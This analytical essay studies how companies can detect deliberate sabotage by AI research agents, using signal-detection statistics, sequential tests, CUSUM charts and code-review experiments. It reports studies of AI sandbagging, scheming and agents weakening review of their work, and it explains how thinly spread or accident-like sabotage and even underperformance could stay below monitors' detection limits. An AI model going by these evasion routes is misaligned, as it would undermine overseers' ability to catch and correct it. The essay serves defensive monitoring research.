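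If an alarm halts the agent until someone responds, the agent also loses working time. If each wait lasts an hour, 999 false alarms a day waste 999 agent-hours, plus whatever other people and agents lose while they wait for the results. These delays matter more as agents do more of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

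Withdrawing a useful model by mistake would do far more harm. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports a survey in which the company's researchers said how much they would give up to avoid losing such agents for three months. The median researcher would sacrifice 30% of the team's computing power or, in answer to a separate question, 40% of its headcount. But these are stated preferences about losing all such agents, and a company that withdraws one model can often use another.

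OpenAI's September report shows how much this substitution can help. In August the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence about the model's hacking abilities. Within a week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the training workloads OpenAI analyzed fell by a further 59%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. A suspicion of deliberate sabotage could be harder to contain, since it might extend to other models the company trained similarly.

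In July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The incident was real, but a false alarm that led to the same response would have halted that training for just as long.

Finally, false alarms may lead reviewers to stop looking. Studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false, though nobody had tested this in intrusion detection when Axelsson wrote. In the example with a d' of 1, at least 98% of the alarms are false at either of the first two thresholds.

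This changes which threshold is best. Suppose that reviewers can read 100 alarms a day and pick them at random. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they read a tenth of the alarms and come across an average of 0.9 sabotaged actions a day. At 0.1%, they read nearly all the alarms and come across 1.8. The looser threshold flags five times as much sabotage, but the reviewers see half as much of it. The cost rule above leaves out this effect because it gives every false alarm the same weight, however many there are.

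### Whether one catch is enough

A company might reply that it doesn't need to catch most sabotage. If the saboteur acts 100 times a day and the monitor detects each act with a probability of 1.8%, the probability that it detects at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.018)^100 = 84%

After three days, the chance of at least one catch is above 99%. If one catch exposes the agent, a detection rate that seems far too low for a single action is more than enough. Anthropic relies on a similar argument for targeted sabotage.

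The calculation assumes that the detections are independent. If all the planted bugs look alike, a monitor that misses one will tend to miss the others, which lowers the chance of catching at least one. But this is a minor difficulty, and so are the false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true alarm comes with about 100 false ones. If a review could reliably separate sabotage from honest work, two or three people could read all 102 records and would probably find the saboteur on the first day.

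The argument fails when there are many false alarms and review cannot settle intent. A hundred false alarms arrive every day whether or not there is a saboteur, so an alarm alone is no evidence of one. Reviewers have to find evidence in the records themselves. Suppose a reviewer opens a record, finds a bug and confirms that it distorted the result. With an honest error rate of 5%, the bug has a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises the probability that it was planted from 0.1% to 2%. The reviewer will reach the same figure for each accidental bug. The monitor has flagged the sabotage, but nobody can tell which of the flagged actions it is. A reviewer who treated every such bug as proof would wrongly accuse an agent about 49 times out of 50.

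The same monitor and base rate give a different result when the sabotage is an incriminating act. Suppose that honest agents send secrets to an outside server once in a million actions and that all 100 sabotaged actions are such thefts. The monitor still detects only 1.8% of them and raises 100 false alarms. But when a reviewer opens the record of a real theft, the evidence multiplies the odds of sabotage by a million, from 1 to 999 to about 1,000 to 1. Reviewers spend some hours on the false alarms, but they then know which agent to stop.

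One such catch should also change how they interpret the agent's other actions. If they now think that one in ten of its actions may be sabotage, a bug with a likelihood ratio of 20 has a 69% probability of being sabotage, up from 2% before the catch.

### How rare sabotage is in tests

The 0.1% base rate used so far is an assumption. Researchers have tried to measure how often current models sabotage their work, mostly in simulations, and the rate they find depends heavily on how they set up the simulations.

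The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied sabotage of safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and three Claude models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. A second language model played the user and made up the results of the assistant's commands. The tasks included summarizing experiments and choosing monitors for other models. In many tasks, such as helping to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, an assistant with aims of its own would have had a reason to do poor work.

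An automated grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. People reviewed a subset of these and judged every one a false positive, mainly because the assistant had given reasonable grounds for a less than ideal choice. Souly and colleagues could not completely rule out sabotage, but their best guess was that the models had occasionally misunderstood the scenario. They also found it hard to tune the grader without confirmed examples of sabotage. A company that has never caught a saboteur has the same trouble estimating its monitor's detection rate.

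A second AISI study, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues), tested four later Claude models and again found no unprompted sabotage, although every model sometimes completed only part of its task. The study also placed the models partway through work in which earlier steps had begun to undermine the research. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of these cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 Preview in none. These percentages measure how often a model continues sabotage that is already under way, so they can't serve as a base rate for ordinary work.

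Finding no sabotage in testing doesn't rule out a rate high enough to matter. A model that sabotaged 0.3% of its runs would have a 5% chance of completing 1,000 independent test runs without sabotaging any. It might also sabotage less often in tests than in real use. Souly and colleagues found that models could often distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real use when asked, and warned that a model might sabotage only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

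In May 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs across 17 simulated deployments that gave them an incentive to sabotage (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026, *Gram*). The researchers attributed many of these cases to what they call overeagerness. According to their blog post, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, some models recognized that a scenario was fictional and played the part of a misaligned AI, while others pursued their assigned goal so hard that they ignored limits the user had left unstated.

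Small changes to the setup greatly affected the rate. It rose to as much as 8% when the model running the simulation tried to provoke misbehavior. In one scenario, the model being tested had to summarize a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing that model. Sabotage fell from 6.2% of runs to 0.2% when the researchers removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights. The rate was generally close to zero in more realistic environments without nudges. In a companion study that used real internal code, no Gemini model schemed unless the researchers added prompts to encourage it.

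Sabotage rates per run also have to be converted to rates per action. If a run has 100 actions and a saboteur spoils one of them, then sabotage in 2% of runs means a base rate of 0.02% per action. With a d' of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 0.4% of alarms would be real. If someone mistakenly used 2.5% as the rate per action, the same monitor would seem to have a precision of 32%. The tests are good evidence that blatant sabotage is rare in current models, but they don't measure the base rate precisely enough for a company to know how seriously to take an alarm.

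Misreading incompetence as intent can inflate these rates as well. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of power-seeking in frontier models, reviewed behavior that an automated judge had flagged and attributed some of it to hallucination or a lack of ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, would finish its task and start on the next one in a queue it could see, without being told to.

### Why a failed task is hardly evidence

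Honest failure is common enough to measure in ordinary work. OpenAI estimated in its November report that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours on their own, up from 23% in March.

If a saboteur always fails on purpose and honest agents fail 54% of the time, a failure is only 1.9 times as likely under sabotage as under honesty (1 / 0.54). The table applies this calculation to several of OpenAI's figures, starting from a base rate of 0.1%. It counts every task that an agent did not complete alone as a failure.

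| Kind of task | Completed without help | Highest likelihood ratio of a failure | Probability of sabotage after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 4.8 | 0.47% |
| Tasks of 2–4 hours | 46% | 1.9 | 0.19% |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours | 35% | 1.5 | 0.15% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% | 1.3 | 0.13% |

These figures are upper limits, since a saboteur may complete some of its tasks properly. By the cost rule, raising an alarm for every failed task of two to four hours would be worthwhile only if a miss were about 540 times as bad as a false alarm.

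The success rates are estimates. OpenAI said in its September report that it used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and left out uncertain ones. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) notes that the company also cautioned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. Neither point affects the conclusion much, because even if the true success rate on tasks of two to four hours were 70%, a failure would have a likelihood ratio of at most 3.3.

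Serious misconduct is much rarer than failure and is therefore stronger evidence of sabotage, but how rare it is depends on the workplace. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions for cases where an agent weakened the review of its work without permission. An automated judge found severe cases in 1.9% of the sessions in a public collection. If none of those sessions involved a saboteur, such an act has a likelihood ratio of at most about 53. The judge found no severe cases in Transluce's own 3,671 sessions, so the same act would be far more incriminating there. A company that used the public figure could badly underestimate how incriminating the act is in its own workplace.

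An open failure is also different from a hidden flaw in work that looks finished. Thursday's evaluation script ran and produced a result, so a quick check would have counted it as a success. OpenAI's success rates don't show how often honest agents leave hidden flaws, although TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that need lengthy human correction. To judge a bug like Thursday's, a reviewer would need to know the rate of hidden errors in similar scripts, and someone would have to measure that rate by closely checking a sample of apparently successful work.

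## What pooling many actions can and cannot recover

A per-action threshold ignores every suspicion score below it, however many such scores an agent collects. Pooling (combining scores from many actions before deciding whether to raise an alarm) recovers much of that evidence. The amount recovered depends on how often the agent commits sabotage and how well the company knows what an honest agent's record would look like.

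The table shows invented scores for an agent that sabotages everything it does. Each score is in standard deviations above the honest average, and the separation (d') is 1. The likelihood ratios of independent actions multiply, so their logarithms add. With a d' of 1, the natural logarithm of an action's likelihood ratio is its score minus 0.5.

| Action | Score | Log likelihood ratio | Running total |
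|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| 11 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| 12 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 7.1 |

A threshold with a 1% false-positive rate is 2.33, and none of the twelve scores reaches it. The most suspicious action, the third, is only about five times as probable under sabotage as under honesty. On its own, it would raise the probability that the agent is a saboteur from 1% to about 5%. The twelve actions together are about 1,200 times as probable under sabotage, which raises that probability from 1% to 92%.

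### Wald's sequential test

The total that should trigger an alarm depends on which errors the company can tolerate. The usual way to set it is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald presented in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, another of his papers from that year, describes the idea as a rule for accumulating cases until the total evidence is strong enough to decide. The investigator chooses the risks of the two possible wrong decisions in advance.

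For a monitor, the test works as follows.

1. Describe how scores would be distributed if the agent were honest, and how they would be distributed if it were a saboteur.
2. Choose the risk α of accusing an honest agent and the risk β of clearing a saboteur. Here α is 0.1% and β is 10%.
3. Set an upper bound of ln((1 − β)/α), which is 6.80, and a lower bound of ln(β/(1 − α)), which is −2.30.
4. After each action, add its log likelihood ratio to the total. Raise an alarm if the total passes the upper bound, clear the agent if it passes the lower one, and otherwise wait for the next action.

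The agent in the table passes the upper bound at its twelfth action. A single action would need a score of 7.3 to pass that bound.

The upper bound limits false alarms because every record that ends in an alarm is at least 900 times as probable under sabotage as under honesty (900 is 0.9/0.001, and its logarithm is 6.80). The total probability of an alarm is therefore also at least 900 times as high for a saboteur as for an honest agent. A saboteur can set off an alarm in at most 100% of tests, so an honest agent does so in at most 1 in 900. The same reasoning with sabotage and honesty swapped gives the lower bound.

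### The CUSUM chart

Wald's test assumes that the agent is either a saboteur from the first action or honest throughout. Suppose the agent in the table first did six honest pieces of work, with scores of −0.4, 0.3, −1.1, 0.6, −0.2 and −0.7. The total would fall to −2.7 after three actions, and the test would clear the agent before the sabotage began. If the monitor kept adding anyway, the total would be −4.5 when the sabotage started and only 2.6 twelve actions later, so the earlier honest work would hide the change in behavior.

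E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge dealt with this in 1954 with the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, a tool for factory quality control that also includes a criterion for when to take corrective action, as EPFL, the Swiss technical university, recounts in its entry on the method. The version for likelihood ratios changes one thing. Whenever the total would fall below zero, the monitor resets it to zero:

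new total = max(0, old total + log likelihood ratio of the latest action)

Over the same six honest actions, the CUSUM total is 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0 and 0. It then climbs exactly as in the table and passes 6.80 at the twelfth sabotaged action.

Factories had long used the Shewhart chart, which in its basic form signals only when a single measurement falls outside fixed limits, much like a per-action threshold. According to Maghsoodloo's university course notes, *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (2013), the CUSUM chart serves mainly to detect gradual shifts, though it can also detect sudden ones better than the Shewhart chart.

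A CUSUM chart never rules an agent honest and stops, so it will eventually raise a false alarm on every honest agent. By a standard approximation, a chart with a bound of 6.80 raises a false alarm about once in 5,700 honest actions and detects full-time sabotage after about 14 actions. A company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day would get about 17 false alarms daily. Raising the bound to 13 would reduce that to one every four weeks, while detection would still take only about 26 actions. That is a far better tradeoff than a per-action threshold offers at the same d', where cutting false alarms tenfold also cuts detections by four fifths.

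These figures apply to an agent that sabotages everything. If it spoils one action in ten, its average score is only 0.1. A chart that subtracts 0.5 from every score then loses 0.4 per action on average, and the total keeps falling back to zero. The monitor has to look for the weaker pattern instead, using

likelihood ratio for the agent = 0.9 + 0.1 × likelihood ratio of the action

The score of 2.1 in the table then adds 0.33 to the total instead of 1.6. The company also has to guess how much sabotage to look for. The maximized sequential probability ratio test, a 2011 extension of Wald's test, does not require choosing a single alternative hypothesis in advance, according to the encyclopedia article *Sequential probability ratio test*. The article also mentions the use of Wald's test on doctors' records, including those of the murderer Harold Shipman.

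### How many actions it takes

The cost of spreading sabotage thinly is easiest to see in a simpler test that averages the scores of a fixed number of actions, n. The average of n honest scores varies with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For a 0.1% risk of a false alarm, the alarm level has to be 3.09/√n above the honest average. To catch 90% of saboteurs, the saboteur's true average has to lie another 1.28/√n above that. The saboteur's average exceeds the honest one by d' times the share of its actions that are sabotaged, so

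n = ((3.09 + 1.28) / (share sabotaged × d'))² ≈ 19 / (share sabotaged × d')²

| Share of actions sabotaged (d' = 1) | Actions needed | Sabotaged actions among them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 19 |
| A tenth | 1,900 | 190 |
| A hundredth | 190,000 | 1,900 |
| A thousandth | 19 million | 19,000 |

Each tenfold drop in the share of sabotage multiplies the number of actions by a hundred.

Better statistical tests reduce these numbers somewhat. In the first row, Wald's test would need only about 12 actions on average to detect sabotage, and about 5 to clear an honest agent, because it stops as soon as the evidence is clear. In the third row, a rule that gives high scores extra weight based on their likelihood ratios would need about 110,000 actions. But no rule based on the same scores avoids the hundredfold growth.

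Instead of keeping every score, a company could count how many of an agent's actions exceed a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate and compare that count with what it expects from an honest agent. In the third row, this would take about 280,000 actions, 50% more than averaging the scores. With a 0.1% false-positive rate, it would take about 640,000. So most of the loss from a per-action threshold comes from judging each alarm on its own, and a company can recover much of it by counting each agent's alarms.

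Detection also depends on whose actions are pooled. In the earlier example, a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are sabotage. If the company pools everything, it needs 19 million actions, or just over six months of work, to detect the sabotage. But suppose it has 100 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day, and one of them commits all the sabotage. That agent sabotages a tenth of its actions, and a separate tally for each agent would reveal this in two days. Separate tallies also raise more false alarms. With 99 honest agents and a 0.1% risk for each, about one round of testing in ten would flag at least one honest agent. If all the agents are copies of one model and spread the sabotage evenly, separate tallies don't help.

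### The square-root relation

Multiplying n by the share sabotaged gives the number of sabotaged actions at which the test becomes reliable:

sabotaged actions = 4.37 × √n / d'

With a d' of 1, an agent can hide about 440 sabotaged actions in 10,000, 4,400 in a million and 44,000 in 100 million. When it does a hundred times as much work, it can hide only ten times as much sabotage, so the share of its work it can safely sabotage falls by a factor of ten.

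This helps defenders if the harm depends on the share of work that is spoiled, as when a saboteur tries to slow down a whole research program. It helps less if the harm depends on the number of spoiled actions, because that number still grows. Pooling does not help against a single plausible bug in the experiment that decides a release.

### Rare and weak signals

Other tests are better than a sum at finding a few moderately suspicious actions among a very large number. Statisticians have studied this problem partly because it also arises in genetics, where a disease may involve many genes that each have a small effect. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, give the example of a biological attack. In its early stages, only a few places in a region would report slightly more of some symptom than usual, and the attack should be detected before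 any of them reports a very high rate.

Their method goes back to a story the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing the results as a whole by comparing the number of significant ones with the number expected by chance. He called this higher criticism. By this test, the psychologist would have needed about 20 significant results to have evidence of a real effect.

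Donoho and Jin extended the comparison from the 5% level to every level up to some maximum:

higher criticism = largest value, over all levels α, of √n × (share of scores past level α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

Level α is the threshold that a share α of honest scores would exceed. The monitor tries every threshold, counts the scores above it, and reports the one where the excess over the count expected from honest work is most surprising. The method doesn't require knowing in advance how much sabotage there is or how suspicious it looks.

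In a later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2015), the same two statisticians simulated a million scores, of which one in a thousand came from a bell curve shifted by two standard deviations. Over 100 repetitions, the higher criticism values were well separated from those of data with no shifted scores. At a 0.1% risk of a false alarm, a test of the average would detect the shifted scores only 14% of the time. A threshold high enough that no honest score is likely to pass it would be six standard deviations, and the chance that any of the 1,000 shifted scores reaches it is about 3%. Counting the scores above a lower threshold, such as 3.5 standard deviations, reveals more. Honest actions should produce about 233 scores above that level, give or take 15, and the shifted ones add another 67.

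There is a limit to what any method can do, and Donoho and Jin give it as a formula. Suppose a share n^(−b) of the actions is sabotaged, with b between 1/2 and 1, so that there are fewer than √n of them. As n grows, the sabotage becomes detectable only if

d' > √(2r × ln n), where r = b − 1/2 if b ≤ 3/4, and r = (1 − √(1 − b))² if b > 3/4

This gives a d' of about 2.1 for 100 sabotaged actions in a million and 3.1 for ten. These are limits for very large samples, and a monitor would need a higher d' at realistic sample sizes.

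Higher criticism reaches this limit over the whole range. A test that uses only the highest score also reaches it when b is at least 3/4, which in a million actions means about 32 sabotaged actions or fewer. In that range, a strict per-action threshold is as good as any other test, and it is the right tool for cases such as stolen passwords, because sabotage this rare is detectable only if individual acts stand out.

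Higher criticism doesn't help much with planted bugs that look like accidents. Its advantage comes from scores so high that honest actions hardly ever produce them, and these bugs can't score that high because their likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the honest error rate. The monitor can only count errors, so the number of bugs needed for reliable detection again grows with the square root of the number of actions. With an honest error rate of 5%, that is about √n bugs in n actions.

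### When nobody knows the honest error rate

Suppose an honest agent leaves an error in 5% of its actions, and a saboteur plants enough bugs to bring the rate to 6%. With the same risks as before, detecting the rise requires checking about 9,600 actions closely enough to find every error. An honest agent would leave about 480 errors in them, and the saboteur about 576. That many checks is practical for a company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day, if machines can do most of the checking.

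This calculation assumes the company knows that the honest rate is 5%. In practice, the company has to estimate that rate, and any error in the estimate looks exactly like a change in the agent's behavior. The next table shows how many checked actions it takes to detect the same rise when the honest rate is uncertain.

| Standard error of the honest rate | Checked actions needed |
|---|---|
| None (known exactly) | 9,600 |
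| 0.1 percentage points | 11,800 |
| 0.2 percentage points | 41,000 |
| 0.23 percentage points or more | No number is enough |

Checking more of the suspect's work gives a more precise estimate of its 6% error rate, but doesn't show whether an honest agent's rate would have been 5% or 6%. If the estimate of the honest rate has a standard error of half a percentage point, the test would catch the saboteur at most 14% of the time, even with unlimited data on the suspect.

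Suspicion scores have the same weakness. With a d' of 1, an agent that spoils 1% of its actions raises its average score by 0.01 standard deviations. A writing style that looks very slightly odd to the monitor could raise an honest agent's average by as much. The 190,000 actions in the earlier table are enough only if the company knows the honest average to well within 0.01 standard deviations. CUSUM charts are also sensitive to errors in this average. If honest scores average 0.25 standard deviations higher than the company believes, the chart with a bound of 6.80 raises a false alarm every 390 actions instead of every 5,700.

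A company would need about 12,000 checked actions to measure an error rate of 5% with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. Those actions would have to come from an agent that the company knows is honest, that is as capable as the suspect, and that does the same tasks. For a new frontier model there is usually no such agent. An older model that the company trusts will probably make more mistakes. If the older model errs in 8% of its actions and the new model would honestly err in 3%, the new model could double its error rate to 6% and still appear more reliable than the older one.

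The new model's own past error rate is also a poor guide, because its tasks change. Suppose an honest agent makes errors in 2% of simple tasks and 10% of hard ones. If three eighths of its tasks are hard, its overall error rate is 5%. If researchers come to trust it and hard tasks grow to half of its work, the rate rises to 6% without any sabotage. A company could correct for this if it knew which tasks were hard, but it would have to judge difficulty without relying on how often the agent failed. Performance can change much more from one model to the next, as when the success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October.

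Honest errors also come in clusters. An agent that misunderstands a data format may make the same mistake in ten scripts in a row. If actions succeed or fail together in groups of ten, 9,600 of them provide only as much information as 960 independent ones, so the company needs 96,000 actions instead of 9,600. Collecting more data can solve this problem, though it can't make up for an unknown baseline.

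Geneticists face the baseline problem too. Donoho and Jin describe the statistician Bradley Efron's observation that genes with no effect don't produce the scores that theory predicts. They follow his remedy, which is to estimate the baseline from the data by subtracting the average of all scores and dividing by their standard deviation. On a leukemia dataset with 3,571 genes, higher criticism then gave a result that chance would produce about five times in 100,000. When they instead built the baseline by randomly shuffling the data, the figure was about one in 100. Both results count as significant, but the choice of baseline changed the probability by a factor of 200.

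Efron's remedy suits a monitor that looks for a few suspicious actions among many ordinary ones, since those few hardly affect the average. It would hide sabotage by an agent that does slightly worse at everything, because subtracting the agent's own average removes the shift that the company is trying to detect.

### Looking for a baseline inside the agent's own record

One alternative is to compare different parts of an agent's work. A model that undermines safety research but does honest work elsewhere should do worse at safety research than its other results suggest. In its February 2026 sabotage report, Anthropic said it was "not confident" it could rely on this comparison, because research areas differ so much. Its broader risk report on the same model repeats the statement, so Anthropic apparently regarded this as a general limit on what it could observe.

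Even with more data, a difference in error rates would not be enough to distinguish sabotage from harder work. Suppose a model makes errors in 5% of its product code and 7% of its safety research code, and the company has checked 20,000 actions of each kind. The difference is more than eight times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. But the model may make more errors in safety research because that work is harder.

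Anthropic did have a rougher comparison. From one model to the next, scores on its safety-related test tasks improved in a similar pattern to scores on its tests of general capability. This comparison would probably reveal a new model that suddenly held back a lot on safety tasks. It would provide little evidence about small amounts of sandbagging, or sandbagging that earlier models had practiced to the same degree. The February report also mentions modest, unexplained declines during training on two tests of knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not believe these declines were sandbagging, but they show that honest training can produce uneven results that nobody can fully explain.

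An agent's earlier and later scores can provide another internal comparison. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) models an agent that takes 50 tests of dangerous capabilities and knows that developers will shut it down or retrain it if its total score gets too high. The paper derives a statistical test for telling such an agent from an incompetent one by its sequence of scores alone. In one simulation with a lenient limit, the agent chose its most dangerous option for roughly the first five to ten tests and then switched mostly to weaker ones. An incompetent agent has no reason to start well and then decline. With a stricter limit, the agent turned to its weakest option sooner and more consistently, which leaves less of a decline to detect, and an agent that underperforms evenly from the start would show no decline at all.

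The direction of errors may be more reliable evidence of sabotage than their number. Suppose, as before, that 90% of planted bugs favor the new model but only half of accidental ones do. Among the 576 errors of the agent with a 6% error rate, about 328 would favor the new model. An honest agent with the same number of errors would average 288, with a standard deviation of 12. That difference is fairly strong evidence whatever the honest error rate is, but it depends on honest errors being evenly split. Researchers tend to look harder for bugs when a result disappoints them, so the accidental bugs that survive may favor the new model more than half the time.

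The company can detect a large rise in errors even with a poor estimate of the honest error rate. If that estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, the company can still reliably detect a rise of about 4.4 points, from 5% to 9.4%. This gives some support to Anthropic's argument that researchers would notice frequent and severe sandbagging. But with the same estimate, an agent could plant a bug in more than 4% of its actions without being reliably detected.

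### Evidence against the agent

Even a successful test does not show which actions were sabotage. Donoho and Jin distinguish between cases where the individual signals can be estimated and cases where it is only possible to tell that some exist. In their simulation of a million scores, about 67 of the roughly 300 scores above 3.5 standard deviations are real signals. The other 933 signals have lower scores, among hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones.

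Planted bugs are just as hard to pick out. Suppose the company knows the honest error rate exactly and has become certain that the agent with 576 errors is a saboteur. About 101 of its bugs are planted and 475 are accidents. If they all look alike, each has about an 18% chance of being deliberate, so calling any one of them sabotage would probably be wrong. The company still has good reason to stop trusting the agent, and it can repair all 576 bugs.

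## Experiments on finding subtle errors and judging intent

Counting an agent's errors only works if someone can find them. The calculations above mostly assume a monitor that finds every error, but real monitors fall well short of that. In experiments published in 2026, language models missed many bugs and reported many that did not exist, and both problems tended to get worse when the bugs were subtle or the code was long. A few other experiments tested whether auditors can tell that a model intends harm. In most of this work, researchers planted the errors or bad intentions, so they knew the right answers, unlike a company that deploys an agent.

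### Reviewers that reject correct code

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five language models short programs and asked whether each met its written requirement. They took more than 700 tasks from three public collections (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs) and paired a correct program with a buggy one for each. The models could not run the code. A "positive" in this paper is a verdict that the code is correct, so a "false negative" is correct code that a model rejects, which someone looking for bugs would call a false alarm.

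The table shows the results when the models only had to answer yes or no. The last three columns use the bell-curve model to convert the error rates into a separation (d'). Here d' measures how well a model distinguishes buggy code from correct code, regardless of intent.

| Model | Bugs caught, HumanEval | Correct code rejected, HumanEval | d', HumanEval | d', MBPP | d', QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
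| GPT-4o | 98% | 26% | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 26% | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% | 26% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 93% | 36% | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 57% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Stronger reviewers catch more bugs. If these models gave graded scores instead of yes-or-no answers, a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate on HumanEval would let GPT-4o catch about 61% of the bugs and Llama, the smallest model, about 6%.

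Four of the five models did worst on QuixBugs, which consists of faulty versions of algorithms. GPT-4o missed 11% of the bugs there and rejected 35% of the correct programs, compared with 2% and 26% on HumanEval. Misses and false alarms rise together when the scores for buggy and correct programs move closer. QuixBugs has only 40 programs, though, so its figures are rough.

Jin and Chen also asked the models to explain each rejection and propose a fix. With this prompt, the number of buggy HumanEval programs GPT-4o accepted fell from four to zero, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 43 to 120 out of 164. It caught four more buggy programs and raised 77 more false alarms, which is about what a lower threshold for rejection would produce with the same d'.

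Of the model's wrongful rejections that came with an explanation, 48% described a nonexistent flaw in the program's logic, often without a checkable example, and another 14% cited a nonexistent requirement. A reviewer trying to judge intent could easily mistake such detailed explanations for evidence.

Half of the programs in this experiment were buggy. If only 5% were, about one in six of the HumanEval programs that GPT-4o rejected in its yes-or-no verdicts would be buggy. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are much better at programming. But the bugs were easier to find than Thursday's in one respect, because each program was a short function with a stated purpose.

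### Better methods with the same models

At the Chinese technology company Tencent, a static analyzer (a program that looks for bugs without running the code) scans every code change. Developers review each alarm once or twice, taking about ten minutes each time. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, collected 433 alarms from the company's advertising software. Human reviewers had found 105 to be real bugs and 328 (76%) to be false alarms.

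The researchers asked four language models to sort the real bugs from the false alarms. With a basic prompt, the models did little better than chance. The researchers then tried LLM4PFA, a method from an earlier paper by Du and others, which checks whether the program could reach the reported failure. For example, a warning that a function will fail on an empty list is a false alarm if an earlier line rules out empty lists. Static analysis extracts the conditions along the path to the failure, and the language model looks up the relevant code and decides whether all the conditions can hold at once.

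| Model | Real bugs kept, basic prompt | False alarms removed, basic prompt | Real bugs kept, path analysis | False alarms removed, path analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 45% | 75% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 83% | 26% | 88% | 94% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 62% | 52% | 79% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 29% | 86% | 95% |

In the bell-curve model, path analysis raised d' from 0.3–0.4 to 2.7–2.9. The models and the alarms were the same, so nearly all of the original overlap came from how the models examined the code. A company that saw only the first result might have concluded that these alarms were inherently ambiguous.

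Du and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the analyzer's alarms are false once they count the cases they had to leave out. If ten of 100 alarms were real, GPT-4o with path analysis would send about nine alarms to reviewers, and seven or eight of those would be real. Reviewers would save more than 15 hours but miss two or three real bugs.

This success may not carry over to subtle sabotage. The study covers three mechanical kinds of bug, such as division by zero, where it is usually possible to work out whether the failure can occur. The researchers also discarded alarms whose status the human reviewers could not settle, and subtle errors are probably more common among those. Because the dataset starts from the analyzer's alarms, it contains no bugs that the analyzer missed.

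### Large files and missing context

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven tools on 265 known security flaws in real software projects. The best two were general coding agents. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, found 62% of the flaws, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 72%. CodeQL, a widely used traditional analyzer, found 14%.

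The flaws the agents missed tended to be in longer files. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, both agents overlooked a project-specific function that reserves memory, so they missed a path on which the program never releases that memory. When the researchers gave the agents lists of such functions for all 50 memory leaks in the test, Codex's detection rate rose from 68% to 90%, and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%. This resembles Tanner's experiments, in which listeners no longer had to remember the tone.

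Claude Code found 80% of the memory leaks but only 36% of the errors in which a program uses memory it has already released. The share of its warnings that matched a known flaw was also lower for these errors, at 18% compared with 40% for leaks. Codex found 40% of these errors, also a smaller share than for leaks, but its warnings about them were no less accurate than its warnings about leaks.

Li and colleagues ran several specialized tools with both an older and a newer model. In the clearest comparison, they tested IRIS, which combines a language model with CodeQL, on 105 flaws in Java projects. They also tested Codex on the same flaws with the newer model.

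| Tool and model | Flaws found, of 105 | Warnings | Share of warnings that matched a known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS with GPT-4 | 43 | 801 | 5% |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | 33 | 443 | 7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 60 | 117 | 51% |

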